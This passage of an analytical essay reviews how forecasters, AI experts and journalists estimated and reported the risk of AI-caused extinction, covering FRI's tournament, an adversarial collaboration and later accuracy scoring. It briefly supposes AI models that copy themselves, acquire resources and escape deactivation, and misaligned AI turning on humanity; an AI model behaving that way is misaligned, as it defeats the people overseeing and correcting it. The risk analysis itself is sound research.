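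Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, took more seriously the possibility that the superforecasters were out of their depth. He quoted at length from Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, who hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey thought that 59 questions had spread the debate too thinly. He would have preferred to argue about when advanced AI would become dangerous if people failed to align it with human aims, and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was hype, like earlier waves of excitement about AI, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His one clear success was with someone who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causes. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer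 scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation.

A reader who had also taken part was harsher in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. He believed FRI had counted him as a superforecaster, and said he wasn't one. He wrote that someone in his group had argued that extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world, and that only about a third of the group joined the discussion. He added that he didn't know what had happened in other groups.

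McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would become this century. He also cited FRI's follow-up survey, in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction at only 1% even if human-level AI arrived by 2070. The two groups had given nearly the same forecasts of AI's 2030 scores on three standard tests, in mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. McCluskey took this to mean that much of the disagreement was about whether high scores indicate general intelligence or only skill at narrow tasks. That is plausible, but similar forecasts of test scores can't confirm it.

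The forecasts dated from 2022, and some already looked wrong. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by 2024, but a leak had just put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $63 million. The superforecasters expected AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human, in 2060, and the experts expected this in 2045. Alexander thought GPT-4 was already close, which made the experts look better.

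Alexander tried to use Metaculus, a website where volunteers make forecasts, to estimate how much a year of news might have moved the forecasters. Between the summer of 2022 and July 2023, the Metaculus estimate rose from 6% to 15% for a catastrophe caused by AI and from 30% to 38% for any global catastrophe. If the superforecasters' estimates rose by the same factors, their 2.13% for an AI catastrophe would become about 5%, and their 9% for any catastrophe would become about 11%. The Metaculus rise counts against Matthews's expectation that estimates fall as people learn more, because people learned a great deal about AI in those months. The evidence isn't strong either way. Alexander suspected that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about extinction, and when FRI asked a few tournament forecasters again in May 2023, most did not want to change their answers.

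### Breaking the estimate into steps

Alexander then tried to find where he and the forecasters disagreed. For AI to cause extinction, he wrote, somebody must build human-level AI, the AI must be misaligned and want to kill everyone, and it must succeed. He estimated by eye from the tournament answers that the forecasters gave human-level AI about an 80% chance of arriving by 2100. He expected them to split about evenly on whether superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would follow. He thought this was enough to explain their low figure for catastrophe, even if they were no more optimistic than others about alignment.

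That is doubtful for someone who starts near his own 33%. An 80% chance followed by a 50% chance gives a 40% chance of superintelligence by 2100. If all the danger came from superintelligence, the superforecasters' 2.13% for catastrophe would imply about a 1 in 19 chance of catastrophe once superintelligence exists. Doubts about whether it will arrive can cut an estimate by a little more than half, but not from 33% to 2%, so the superforecasters must also have been fairly confident that people would handle such a system.

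Alexander agreed that more was needed to explain the figure for extinction, and concluded that the forecasters thought AI more likely to kill many people than to kill everyone. For example, humans might fight a war with AI and win, AI might help terrorists build a biological weapon without having any plan of its own, or AI might defeat humanity but let people go on living in some form. The medians fit this, since the superforecasters' figure for extinction is about 18% of their figure for catastrophe, and the AI experts' is 25%. These are ratios between medians and not any individual's view, but they suggest that the groups differed more about whether an AI catastrophe would happen than about how it would end.

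### From 33% to 20–25%

Alexander then had to decide whether to change his own estimate. On what he called the inside view, people consider that the experts disagree with them and report whatever still feels right. On the outside view, they remember that they want others to defer to experts, such as people who wrongly think vaccines don't work, and conclude that it would be hypocritical not to defer themselves.

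The outside view led Scott Alexander to lower his estimate of the risk, but McCluskey's account led him to raise it again. He wrote that it was easy to defer to "experts" in the abstract, but much harder after hearing what he considered the same bad arguments he met everywhere else. He settled on 20–25%, although he thought the tournament could justify at most 5%, or perhaps 10% after a year of news.

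Alexander's move from 33% to between 20% and 25% is what a person would get by averaging their own estimate with the experts' 3% and giving the experts between about a quarter and two-fifths of the weight. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% instead gives almost the same weights. The eightfold gap between the two groups, which The Economist presented as the news, therefore hardly matters to someone who starts at 33%, as Alexander did.

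Alexander ended by joking that, since each group had refused to change its mind when respected people disagreed, he should follow their example and refuse to change his. Their example doesn't justify stubbornness, because at least one of the groups must have been wrong not to move. His reason for keeping his estimate high has a similar weakness. It relies heavily on the impressions of one participant who already shared his worry, and people who look for confirmation tend to find such witnesses. Alexander was unusually open about this, and readers can follow every step by which he arrived at his number. The tournament did change his estimate by 8 to 13 percentage points, though it changed few minds among its participants.

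### The low figure as an argument

None of these writers claimed that the superforecasters had shown the danger to be exaggerated. One commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion did, arguing that Tetlock's earlier work showed that experts predict badly and superforecasters much better, so "we should all revise our views on AI xrisk" (existential risk).

Other commenters had different objections. One knew excellent forecasters with much higher estimates, and named Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record on relevant questions. If so, the finding that forecasters think the risk is low holds for the people FRI recruited but not for good forecasters in general. Another, writing as titotal, suspected that the experts had anchored on earlier predictions of AI risk. FRI had shown participants a list of these, most of them around 5%, and experts may have stayed close to that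 figure while superforecasters felt freer to depart from it. Nobody in the discussion tested this, but if true, it would explain some of the gap and favour the superforecasters' lower estimates.

Another commenter argued that AI safety workers stand to gain money and status by exaggerating the danger. One reply said that AI developers likewise gain by playing it down, so the argument supports neither conclusion. Another said that FRI had not set out to recruit safety workers specifically, but its writer later added a note that they were less sure of this. A third commenter thought that people who want to be rich and famous have many better options than AI safety research. Motives may have played some part, but one can't tell from the median forecasts.

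A softer version of the argument appears in Luckbox magazine's *Is AI Exciting New Tech or an Existential Threat?* Its subheading, about experts and superforecasters who "can't reach consensus on humanity's fate", presents the gap as a puzzle. The opening describes the experts as "a little apprehensive" and the forecasters as much less concerned, and gives the chance of extinction as 3% for the experts and "less than 1%" for the forecasters. Rounding the forecasters' 0.38% that way hides most of the ratio, because a reader may picture 0.9% and a gap of about three to one. The writer calls the chance of extinction slim but the experts' 12% chance of losing a tenth of humanity "frightening". This presents a 3% chance of extinction as good news, though the experts thought both outcomes were real possibilities.

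Wash Park Prophet's *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?*, a blog post of 21 July 2023, opens with the blogger's statement that he trusts superforecasters over domain experts because of their better track record. He lists both groups' figures for each risk, with the ratio between them, and notes that both ranked AI and nuclear war highest among possible catastrophes. He took the superforecasters' 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction as the better numbers, but found them "still troublingly high".

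## Vox in 2024: why the two groups disagree

The early stories left open whether a longer and better-run debate would have brought the two groups together. Dylan Matthews returned to the subject in Vox's *Why can’t anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), published on 13 March. He said he had written a lot about whether AI could kill everyone and still did not know where he came down. He reported on a second FRI study, which tried to find out why the two groups' estimates differ, and did not try to pick the better one. His story is the clearest example of a writer treating the gap as a puzzle.

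### Eight weeks of argument

FRI's study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together, usually under a neutral moderator. They learn to state each other's views fairly and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe two groups of eleven people in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. FRI picked them for the quality of their reasoning and their willingness to cooperate. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to give figures above 10%. It found them largely through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

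Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The term covers extinction and any collapse that leaves fewer than a million people alive, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Matthews summarized this as "extinction or, at best, hell on earth".

In April and May 2023, the participants wrote out their reasons, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls every two weeks. FRI staff moderated about 35 of the calls. On each call, both people had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also had a reading list, mainly a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, and three question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The study therefore tested more thoroughly whether the case for concern could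 persuade sceptics than whether the sceptics' case could persuade the concerned group.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Matthews reported the medians, which suggest that each group moved slightly towards the other, but the sceptics' mean fell. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs and one only corrected a typo, so as a group they hardly moved.

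In the concerned group, six people lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. But three of the six said they did so because of the public and political response to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. One of them went from 60% to 30%, partly because governments now seemed more likely to slow AI research. Matthews left these explanations out, so his readers would naturally attribute the whole five-point drop to the discussions. Even after the drop, the most worried sceptic's forecast (2%) was still lower than that of the least worried member of the concerned group (2.4%).

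### Did they understand each other?

Some readers of the tournament results, including Scott Alexander, had suspected that the superforecasters never properly took in the arguments for worry. FRI designed the new study partly to test this. At the end, it asked both groups for the best arguments on each side, and their lists matched fairly well. Concerned participants could explain that killing everybody is hard and that most arguments for the danger are theoretical. Sceptics could explain why it is hard to make an AI system pursue human aims, and why competition might make companies careless.

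Matthews concluded that differences in access to information and a lack of exposure to other views do not explain the disagreement, because so much reading and talking would otherwise have moved people further. Rosenberg and colleagues are more cautious and call the evidence for this moderate. Some participants complained that the other side still misunderstood them, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group. The researchers also allow that there may be a deeper kind of understanding than being able to summarise an argument, and that it may take longer than eight weeks to develop. Still, after 80 hours it is hard to argue that the sceptics hadn't heard the case.

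### What a crux is, and why the best one did so little

The groups also looked for cruxes, which in this study are questions that events will answer fairly soon, usually by 2030, and whose answers would change somebody's forecast for 2100. A useful crux has to be uncertain as well as important. In FRI's example, Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If that happens, she will raise her forecast to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. The two figures average 20% when weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, as consistent forecasts must.

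Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four that took about an hour each. The question that would do most to bring the groups together is whether METR or a similar body will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and escape deactivation. METR is an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

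FRI paired every sceptic with every concerned participant, making 121 pairs, and calculated how much the answer would help each pair. It called the two people in the median pair Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptical) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

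Blake put the chance of a yes at 15% and Yael put it at 31.5%. FRI combined these into 22%, using the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap after the answer is then 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than before. FRI published a slightly larger reduction of 1.2 points, or 5.35%, apparently because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then applies the percentage to the original 22.7 points.

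Matthews described 22.7 points as the average gap between the paired participants, but it is the gap between Blake and Yael. The average over all 121 pairs, which equals the difference between the two groups' means, was 27.9 points at the start and 23.3 at the end. The error hardly changes the number, but it presents a calculation about two people as a result for everyone.

He also wrote that a yes would make the sceptics more worried and a no would make the pessimists less worried. Both statements are true of the groups, but together they suggest that either answer would narrow the gap. For Blake and Yael, a yes would widen it by more than seven points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The expected narrowing comes entirely from the more likely answer, a no, which would make Yael less worried.

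The number is so small partly because of arithmetic. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The median sceptic would go up to 1%, ten times the starting figure, if METR found these abilities, but saw only a 1% chance that METR would find them.

Matthews concluded that the main disagreement is not about the next few years. That is fair, with two reservations. First, the groups did expect different things by 2030. The median concerned participant gave the METR finding a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%, though learning who was right would not change their forecasts for 2100 very much. Second, several surprises in a row might move people much further than any one of them, but FRI asked about one event at a time and has no figures on this.

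### Whose change of mind would count

Matthews left out the study's finding that, among the questions due to be answered by 2030, the most informative one for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned participants, the question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates by 2030. If that happened, the median concerned participant would drop from 25% to 6%. Of the nine sceptics who answered the same question, seven would not change their forecast. The sceptics would move most if the tournament's median superforecaster reached 5%, in which case their own median would rise to 1%.

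Rosenberg and colleagues think people are more likely to treat a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence than simply to follow their friends. Either way, each side discounts the other's authorities, and an announcement from one camp could increase their disagreement. FRI calculated that the question about alignment researchers would, on average, widen the disagreement in the median pair by about 10%.

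This matters for newspaper readers too, because they face a choice between the same two kinds of authority when they read about the gap. Matthews could have reported that eight weeks of discussion had not led the participants to trust each other's authorities.

### The thousand years that Vox left out

Matthews wrote that the optimists expected human-level AI to take longer to build. Some thought it would need fundamental breakthroughs, and many thought robots would have to catch up too, because human-level AI would have to do physical tasks such as flipping a pancake as well as write code.

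Both groups expect very capable AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagree about what happens next. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045. The sceptics' median was 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics said never. Sceptics expected that a long tail of important tasks would still need people. The median sceptic also gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be in wide use, for reasons such as cost or a collective decision, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

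Participants disagreed about whether rapid economic growth would be a sign of danger. Karger had seen growth expectations as a key to explaining the gap in the tournament, and the two groups were far apart here too. The median probability of a year with more than 15% world growth by 2070 was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics. But ten of the 22 participants thought such a boom would signal higher risk, eight thought it would signal lower risk, and four saw no connection. Someone who expects a boom may take it as evidence that people have learned to control very powerful systems.

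At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of harms from AI over a longer period, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

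The rows may not add up, since the middle person can be different in each. Over a thousand years the two groups nearly agree on the total risk, but the concerned group put most of it before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the following centuries.

Matthews did not mention this result, although it is in the study's abstract. Six months later, *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that interviewed Karger, led with the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years. That choice has its own slant, because the sceptics' 30% includes outcomes that leave everyone alive but miserable, and it covers a period in which the sceptics expect almost everything about the world to change.

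The two groups' final medians for existential catastrophe by 2100, 20% and 0.12%, differ by a factor of about 170. Widening the list of harms without changing the date reduces the factor to less than five but leaves the groups 27 points apart. Extending the period to a thousand years then reduces the difference to ten points. So a good part of the dispute is over when the harm would come and how bad it would be. That dispute still matters, because someone who expects the danger in 2300 has much more time to prepare than someone who expects it in 2045.

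### Who has to prove what

Matthews was most interested in FRI's last explanation, that the groups have different worldviews. He had already reported from the tournament that each side thought the other was making the extraordinary claim and had to prove it, but this time he discussed the point at much greater length. Sceptics start from the fact that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants start from what happens to a species that meets a more intelligent one. He compared superhuman AI to an alien species arriving on Earth, and recalled that Neanderthals disappeared when *Homo sapiens* spread, without anyone necessarily having wanted them to.

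The two starting points lead to very different estimates. Sceptics argued that many separate things would have to go wrong before AI killed everyone. If there were five such steps and each had an even chance, the chance of all five would be about 3%. Yael, one of the concerned participants, granted that extinction requires a chain of steps but said that survival does too, because people must solve the technical problem, coordinate and avoid reckless mistakes. On that view, the same arithmetic gives a 3% chance that things go well, so it can't settle the disagreement.

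The worldview explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence on cruxes. For the cruxes, participants gave numbers that anybody can recalculate, while the worldviews are the researchers' interpretation of what participants wrote and said. "Worldview" can also easily become a name for whatever disagreement the other explanations don't account for.

Facts might still narrow the split between the two groups. One of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts did so after learning more about how often other species died out once humans had arrived. The Neanderthal comparison depends on that record, so biologists could in principle help test it long before 2100. But one person's change of mind is only weak evidence that facts can narrow the split.

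Matthews thought most people outside the field would find "the machines will kill us all" the more extraordinary claim, but said he understood the pessimists' reasoning. He presented the alien species as their view, not his own. This explanation is probably the story's most helpful one for a general reader, because it shows how two intelligent people can look at the same evidence and give answers more than a hundred times apart.

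### What 22 people can show

Matthews introduced the study as a follow-up to the disagreement between experts and superforecasters, and wrote as though the same two groups had taken part again. In brackets he identified the sceptics as "the superforecasters" and the pessimists as "the experts". But two of the eleven sceptics were experts, and several of the pessimists had strong public forecasting records. The labels make the dispute look like one between knowledge and forecasting skill, when both groups had some of each.

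The numbers also aren't comparable with the tournament's. Matthews didn't quote the tournament's 3% for AI experts, so a reader who first met the subject in his story would think "the experts" put the danger at 20% or 25%. The concerned group's figure is much higher than the tournament experts' mainly because FRI sought out people who would give a high one. It also covers a somewhat broader outcome, but that can't account for much of the difference. The sceptics' 0.12% is likewise lower than the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% because FRI took only people who had answered below 1%.

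Someone who shared the median AI expert's 3% estimate would have been too worried for one group and not worried enough for the other, so the study can't directly explain the eightfold gap in the tournament. It explains a gap of roughly 170 to 1 between people near the two extremes of opinion, while the headline's "anyone" covers many people whom FRI deliberately left out. The same reasons may well apply less strongly to people in the middle, but nobody tested this. Each group's median also comes from only eleven people.

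The study offered much better conditions for persuasion than the tournament did: one subject, moderators, paid time and partners chosen for being cooperative. Its participants still barely changed their estimates, so poor comment threads were probably not the main reason that the tournament's participants didn't either. But people with strong, settled opinions may be the hardest to persuade, and someone torn between 1% and 10% might have learned more from the same eight weeks.

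### Knowing more about the question

Matthews ended with the late philosopher Hilary Putnam's view that philosophy makes progress because people come to understand how difficult its questions are, and why. Matthews felt much the same about FRI's study. He still didn't know how worried to be about AI, but he better understood why that is hard to decide.

This is a common result of such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) draws on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars from 13 completed projects, which usually ended with a deeper understanding of the problem and no clear winner. About 34% of the scholars surveyed reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated. The sample leaves out projects that collapsed, so it probably makes the method look more successful than it is. FRI's participants also had a handicap that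 most scientists don't, because the evidence they agreed would matter won't arrive until 2030.

Matthews's ending is honest and fits the study better than "the risk is overstated" or "nobody knows" would have, but he gave up a little early on the question of how worried to be. FRI had also asked both groups for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned median was 32% and the sceptical median 1%. A 1% chance of losing at least 60% of 8 billion people is an expected loss of 48 million lives or more. Matthews mostly presents the sceptics as "optimists", but one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of such a disaster than to a 25% chance.

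## Vox in 2025: both groups had underestimated AI progress

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had known answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could check participants' forecasts against events for the first time. It published the scores on 2 September. Three days later, Dylan Matthews wrote about them in Vox under the headline "A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress ..."

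FRI's own account was less sweeping. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. This matters for the extinction figures because the main reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% is their record of accuracy.

### How FRI scored the short-term questions

FRI counts 172 questions in the tournament, probably because it counts each deadline of a question separately. The 38 with known answers covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, AI test scores and other signs of AI progress. Participants finished forecasting at the end of October 2022, so they made their June 2025 forecasts two years and eight months ahead. That is further ahead than for most of the questions on which superforecasters earned their title, but only about a thirtieth of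 the way to 2100.

Some questions asked whether an event would happen, and others asked for a number, such as the price of a kilogram of hydrogen. For the numeric questions, forecasters spread their probability over a range of values and scored well if they put much of it near the true value. FRI reported the gaps between groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above the average has beaten about 84% of the others.

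FRI compared the superforecasters with experts answering questions in their own field and with a sample of educated members of the public. It also tested two rules that need no judgement, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend.

### The four AI results

Three of the AI questions asked how well the best systems would score by June 2025 on standard tests: MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes, and the ratios are calculated from those probabilities.

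| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The first three rows presumably give the chance of a score at least as high as the one AI systems reached, since the chance of any exact score is close to zero. The averages are simple means of the four rows, which cover four of the 38 questions. FRI's set included other indicators of AI progress.

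Some of the forecasts were not bad. The experts thought the QuALITY result almost as likely as not, and events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 25% chance do happen a quarter of the time. Both groups clearly missed on the Olympiad. The superforecasters had given the result a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, for Brier scores of 1.91 and 1.67. Both are very poor, since the worst possible score is 2.

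The table is compatible with Peter McCluskey's observation that the two groups gave nearly the same forecasts of the 2030 scores on these tests. The groups could agree on the most likely scores even though the experts gave surprising results a higher probability.

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But improvements in language models contributed to all four, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than one result alone. In that case, a reader who had trusted superforecasters three times as much as experts on the pace of AI could reasonably now trust the two about equally.

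### A tie on all questions together

Across all 38 questions, the gap in accuracy between the most and least accurate groups of tournament participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile on a bell curve. The gap was not statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it.

Both groups were far too optimistic about climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer, which helps explain how the two groups could score level overall even if the experts did better on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

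The superforecasters had expected less change than the experts in both green technology and AI. This made their forecasts more accurate for green technology, which developed slowly, and less accurate for AI, which developed fast. The same tendency could partly explain their low estimate of extinction risk, since they started from the assumption that such things don't happen. FRI's scoring can't settle whether this tendency will help their forecast of extinction by 2100, as it did with carbon capture, or hurt it, as it did with the Mathematical Olympiad.

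Individual forecasters did no better than either of FRI's simple rules, much like the political experts Tetlock had studied decades earlier. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting little change works well on such questions. The no-change rule would also put the chance of human extinction at zero, but its good score on these questions is not evidence that this is right, because the rule will look accurate as long as nothing happens.

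The participants did beat the educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile. FRI also found that the participants' median forecast was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's own. If the same holds for long-range questions, which nobody can check yet, a group's median deserves more weight than one person's p(doom), however eminent the person.

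### What the Vox headline left out

Matthews opened his story with two well-informed people who disagreed. François Chollet created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, and a test of reasoning called ARC-AGI. He had a reputation as a sceptic, but he now expected human-level AI sooner than he had before, because researchers had made progress on obstacles he considered important. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews leading AI researchers on his podcast, had become more doubtful. He saw no easy way to make AI models learn on the job from their own failures, as people do.

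Matthews asked how someone who knew less than either man should decide between them, and introduced FRI's tournament as one of the most promising ways to settle such disputes. At that point he was discussing how fast AI is progressing, and extinction risk came up mainly in the tournament's name.

The scoring could do little to decide between Chollet and Patel. Patel doubted whether a model can keep learning while it works, but MATH, MMLU and QuALITY measure how well a model answers questions. A model could exceed every forecast on the three tests without showing that it can keep learning.

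The headline, "They were all wrong", is fair in that both groups missed in the same direction on the four AI results, but it doesn't tell readers that the forecasts were too low. Someone who thinks AI is overhyped could assume that the experts had expected too much. In its heading for the same finding, FRI wrote that respondents had underestimated AI progress, "especially superforecasters".

"All" also hides the difference between 9.7% and 24.6%, and "experts" wrongly includes the superforecasters. Readers who remembered the 2023 stories, which described superforecasters as people who beat experts, would not learn from the headline that the experts had done better on AI. The tournament was also not mainly a test of forecasting AI progress.

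On all four results in the table, both groups gave less than an even chance to what happened. If the forecasters had simply been guessing, some of their AI forecasts would probably have been too high and others too low. Their errors are therefore more useful than "nobody knows" implies, because they suggest which way to correct a forecast of AI test scores.

### Who else reported the scores

Few other news outlets seem to have covered the story. Ground News, a site that tracks which outlets carry a story, lists two articles under *A Tournament Tried to Test How Well Experts Could Forecast AI Progress*, both copies of the Vox piece. Such trackers miss newsletters and much of the specialist press, so the true number may be higher. Still, The Economist, Vox, Freethink and Astral Codex Ten had all covered the original forecasts within weeks.

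FRI announced its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers had argued at length over the 2023 results, but the post attracted no comments. In it, FRI reported "overall performance parity" between superforecasters and experts, and said that both had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. That summary is balanced, but it leaves out that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more, and it doesn't cover whether the scores favour either group's extinction estimate. FRI discussed that question in its longer newsletter post.

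A tie is also a less exciting story than a disagreement about human extinction. Newspaper readers who were told in 2023 that superforecasters had an outstanding record probably never heard that their record on AI was now worse than the experts'.

### Other checks on AI forecasts

Superforecasters also underestimated AI progress outside the tournament. Between 2021 and 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores and compared them with the results. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. The superforecasters, recruited through the forecasting company Hypermind, missed by the widest margins. On MMLU, for example, they expected 57% and the best model scored 68%, a result they had considered very unlikely.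 Steinhardt and volunteers on Metaculus did best.

Other checks had milder results. Open Philanthropy examined an AI forecasting tournament on Metaculus. If forecasts are unbiased, the true values should fall near the top of forecasters' ranges as often as near the bottom. Across all the questions combined, the analysis found no sign that forecasts were systematically too high or too low. But it used the forecasts as they stood when each question closed, after forecasters had seen the news up to that point. Participants in the tournament of superforecasters and AI experts had to submit their forecasts before ChatGPT existed.

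Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of forecasts for AI scores in 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Forecasters expected 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and the result was 72.6%. Their forecast for Cybench, which tests hacking skills, was 20 points too low. So people can forecast AI progress fairly well over a short period, though several of their larger errors were again underestimates.

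Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The result suits Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AI matching humans across the board by 2030, though he also reports that his own forecasts were too slow. He ranks people by how well they foresaw AI's abilities, which is a different skill from judging how dangerous those abilities will be.

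Together, these checks make it hard to attribute the tournament's AI result to bad luck on four questions. Superforecasters came last among the forecasting specialists in Steinhardt's and Todd's comparisons, as they had in FRI's. Their general forecasting skill apparently gives them no advantage in predicting the pace of AI progress, and may even be a handicap if part of that skill is expecting things to stay much as they are.

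### Does this make the experts right about extinction?

After the scoring, a writer who prefers the superforecasters' lower estimate because of their record has to explain why forecasters who misjudged AI's progress would judge its dangers well. One possible explanation is that someone can know little about language models but a great deal about wars, governments and how societies cope with emergencies, and extinction depends on those as well.

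The same reasoning limits what the experts gain. Forecasting a MATH score requires knowing how quickly models improve and how hard companies are trying. Forecasting extinction also requires judging whether AI systems would act against people, whether anybody would stop them, and whether they could kill nearly everyone. An expert who is right about the scores could still be wrong about any of these other questions.

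FRI's earlier results suggest that faster AI progress than expected might do little to change the gap. In its follow-up survey, which asked both groups to assume human-level AI by 2070, superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 1% and experts put it at 6%, still six times as high. If both groups did underestimate the speed of AI, that is a reason to think their forecasts are somewhat low, but it gives little reason to think the forecasts should be the same.

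The Forecasting Research Institute also tested whether participants' short-term accuracy was related to their estimates of long-term risks. It divided them into four equal groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-term accuracy gives "limited evidence" so far about whose long-term estimates to believe.

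Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict other participants' answers. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute listed among its main findings that people in both groups who were good at this gave lower estimates of risk. Actual accuracy can now be measured for some questions, and it has no such link with low estimates. The low extinction estimates of the best reciprocal scorers are therefore weaker evidence against the experts' 3% than they first appeared.

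The lack of a correlation does not prove that accuracy and risk estimates are unrelated. There were only 38 questions, and on most of them a rule that used no knowledge of the subject did as well as the participants. Such questions are poor at separating good forecasters from lucky ones, so a real link could go undetected. The result also pools all subjects, so people who foresaw AI's progress count the same as people who foresaw the price of hydrogen.

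The next batch of questions closes in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superhuman AI, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, which is almost no evidence about which group to trust.

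## September 2026: news stories that quoted insiders' odds

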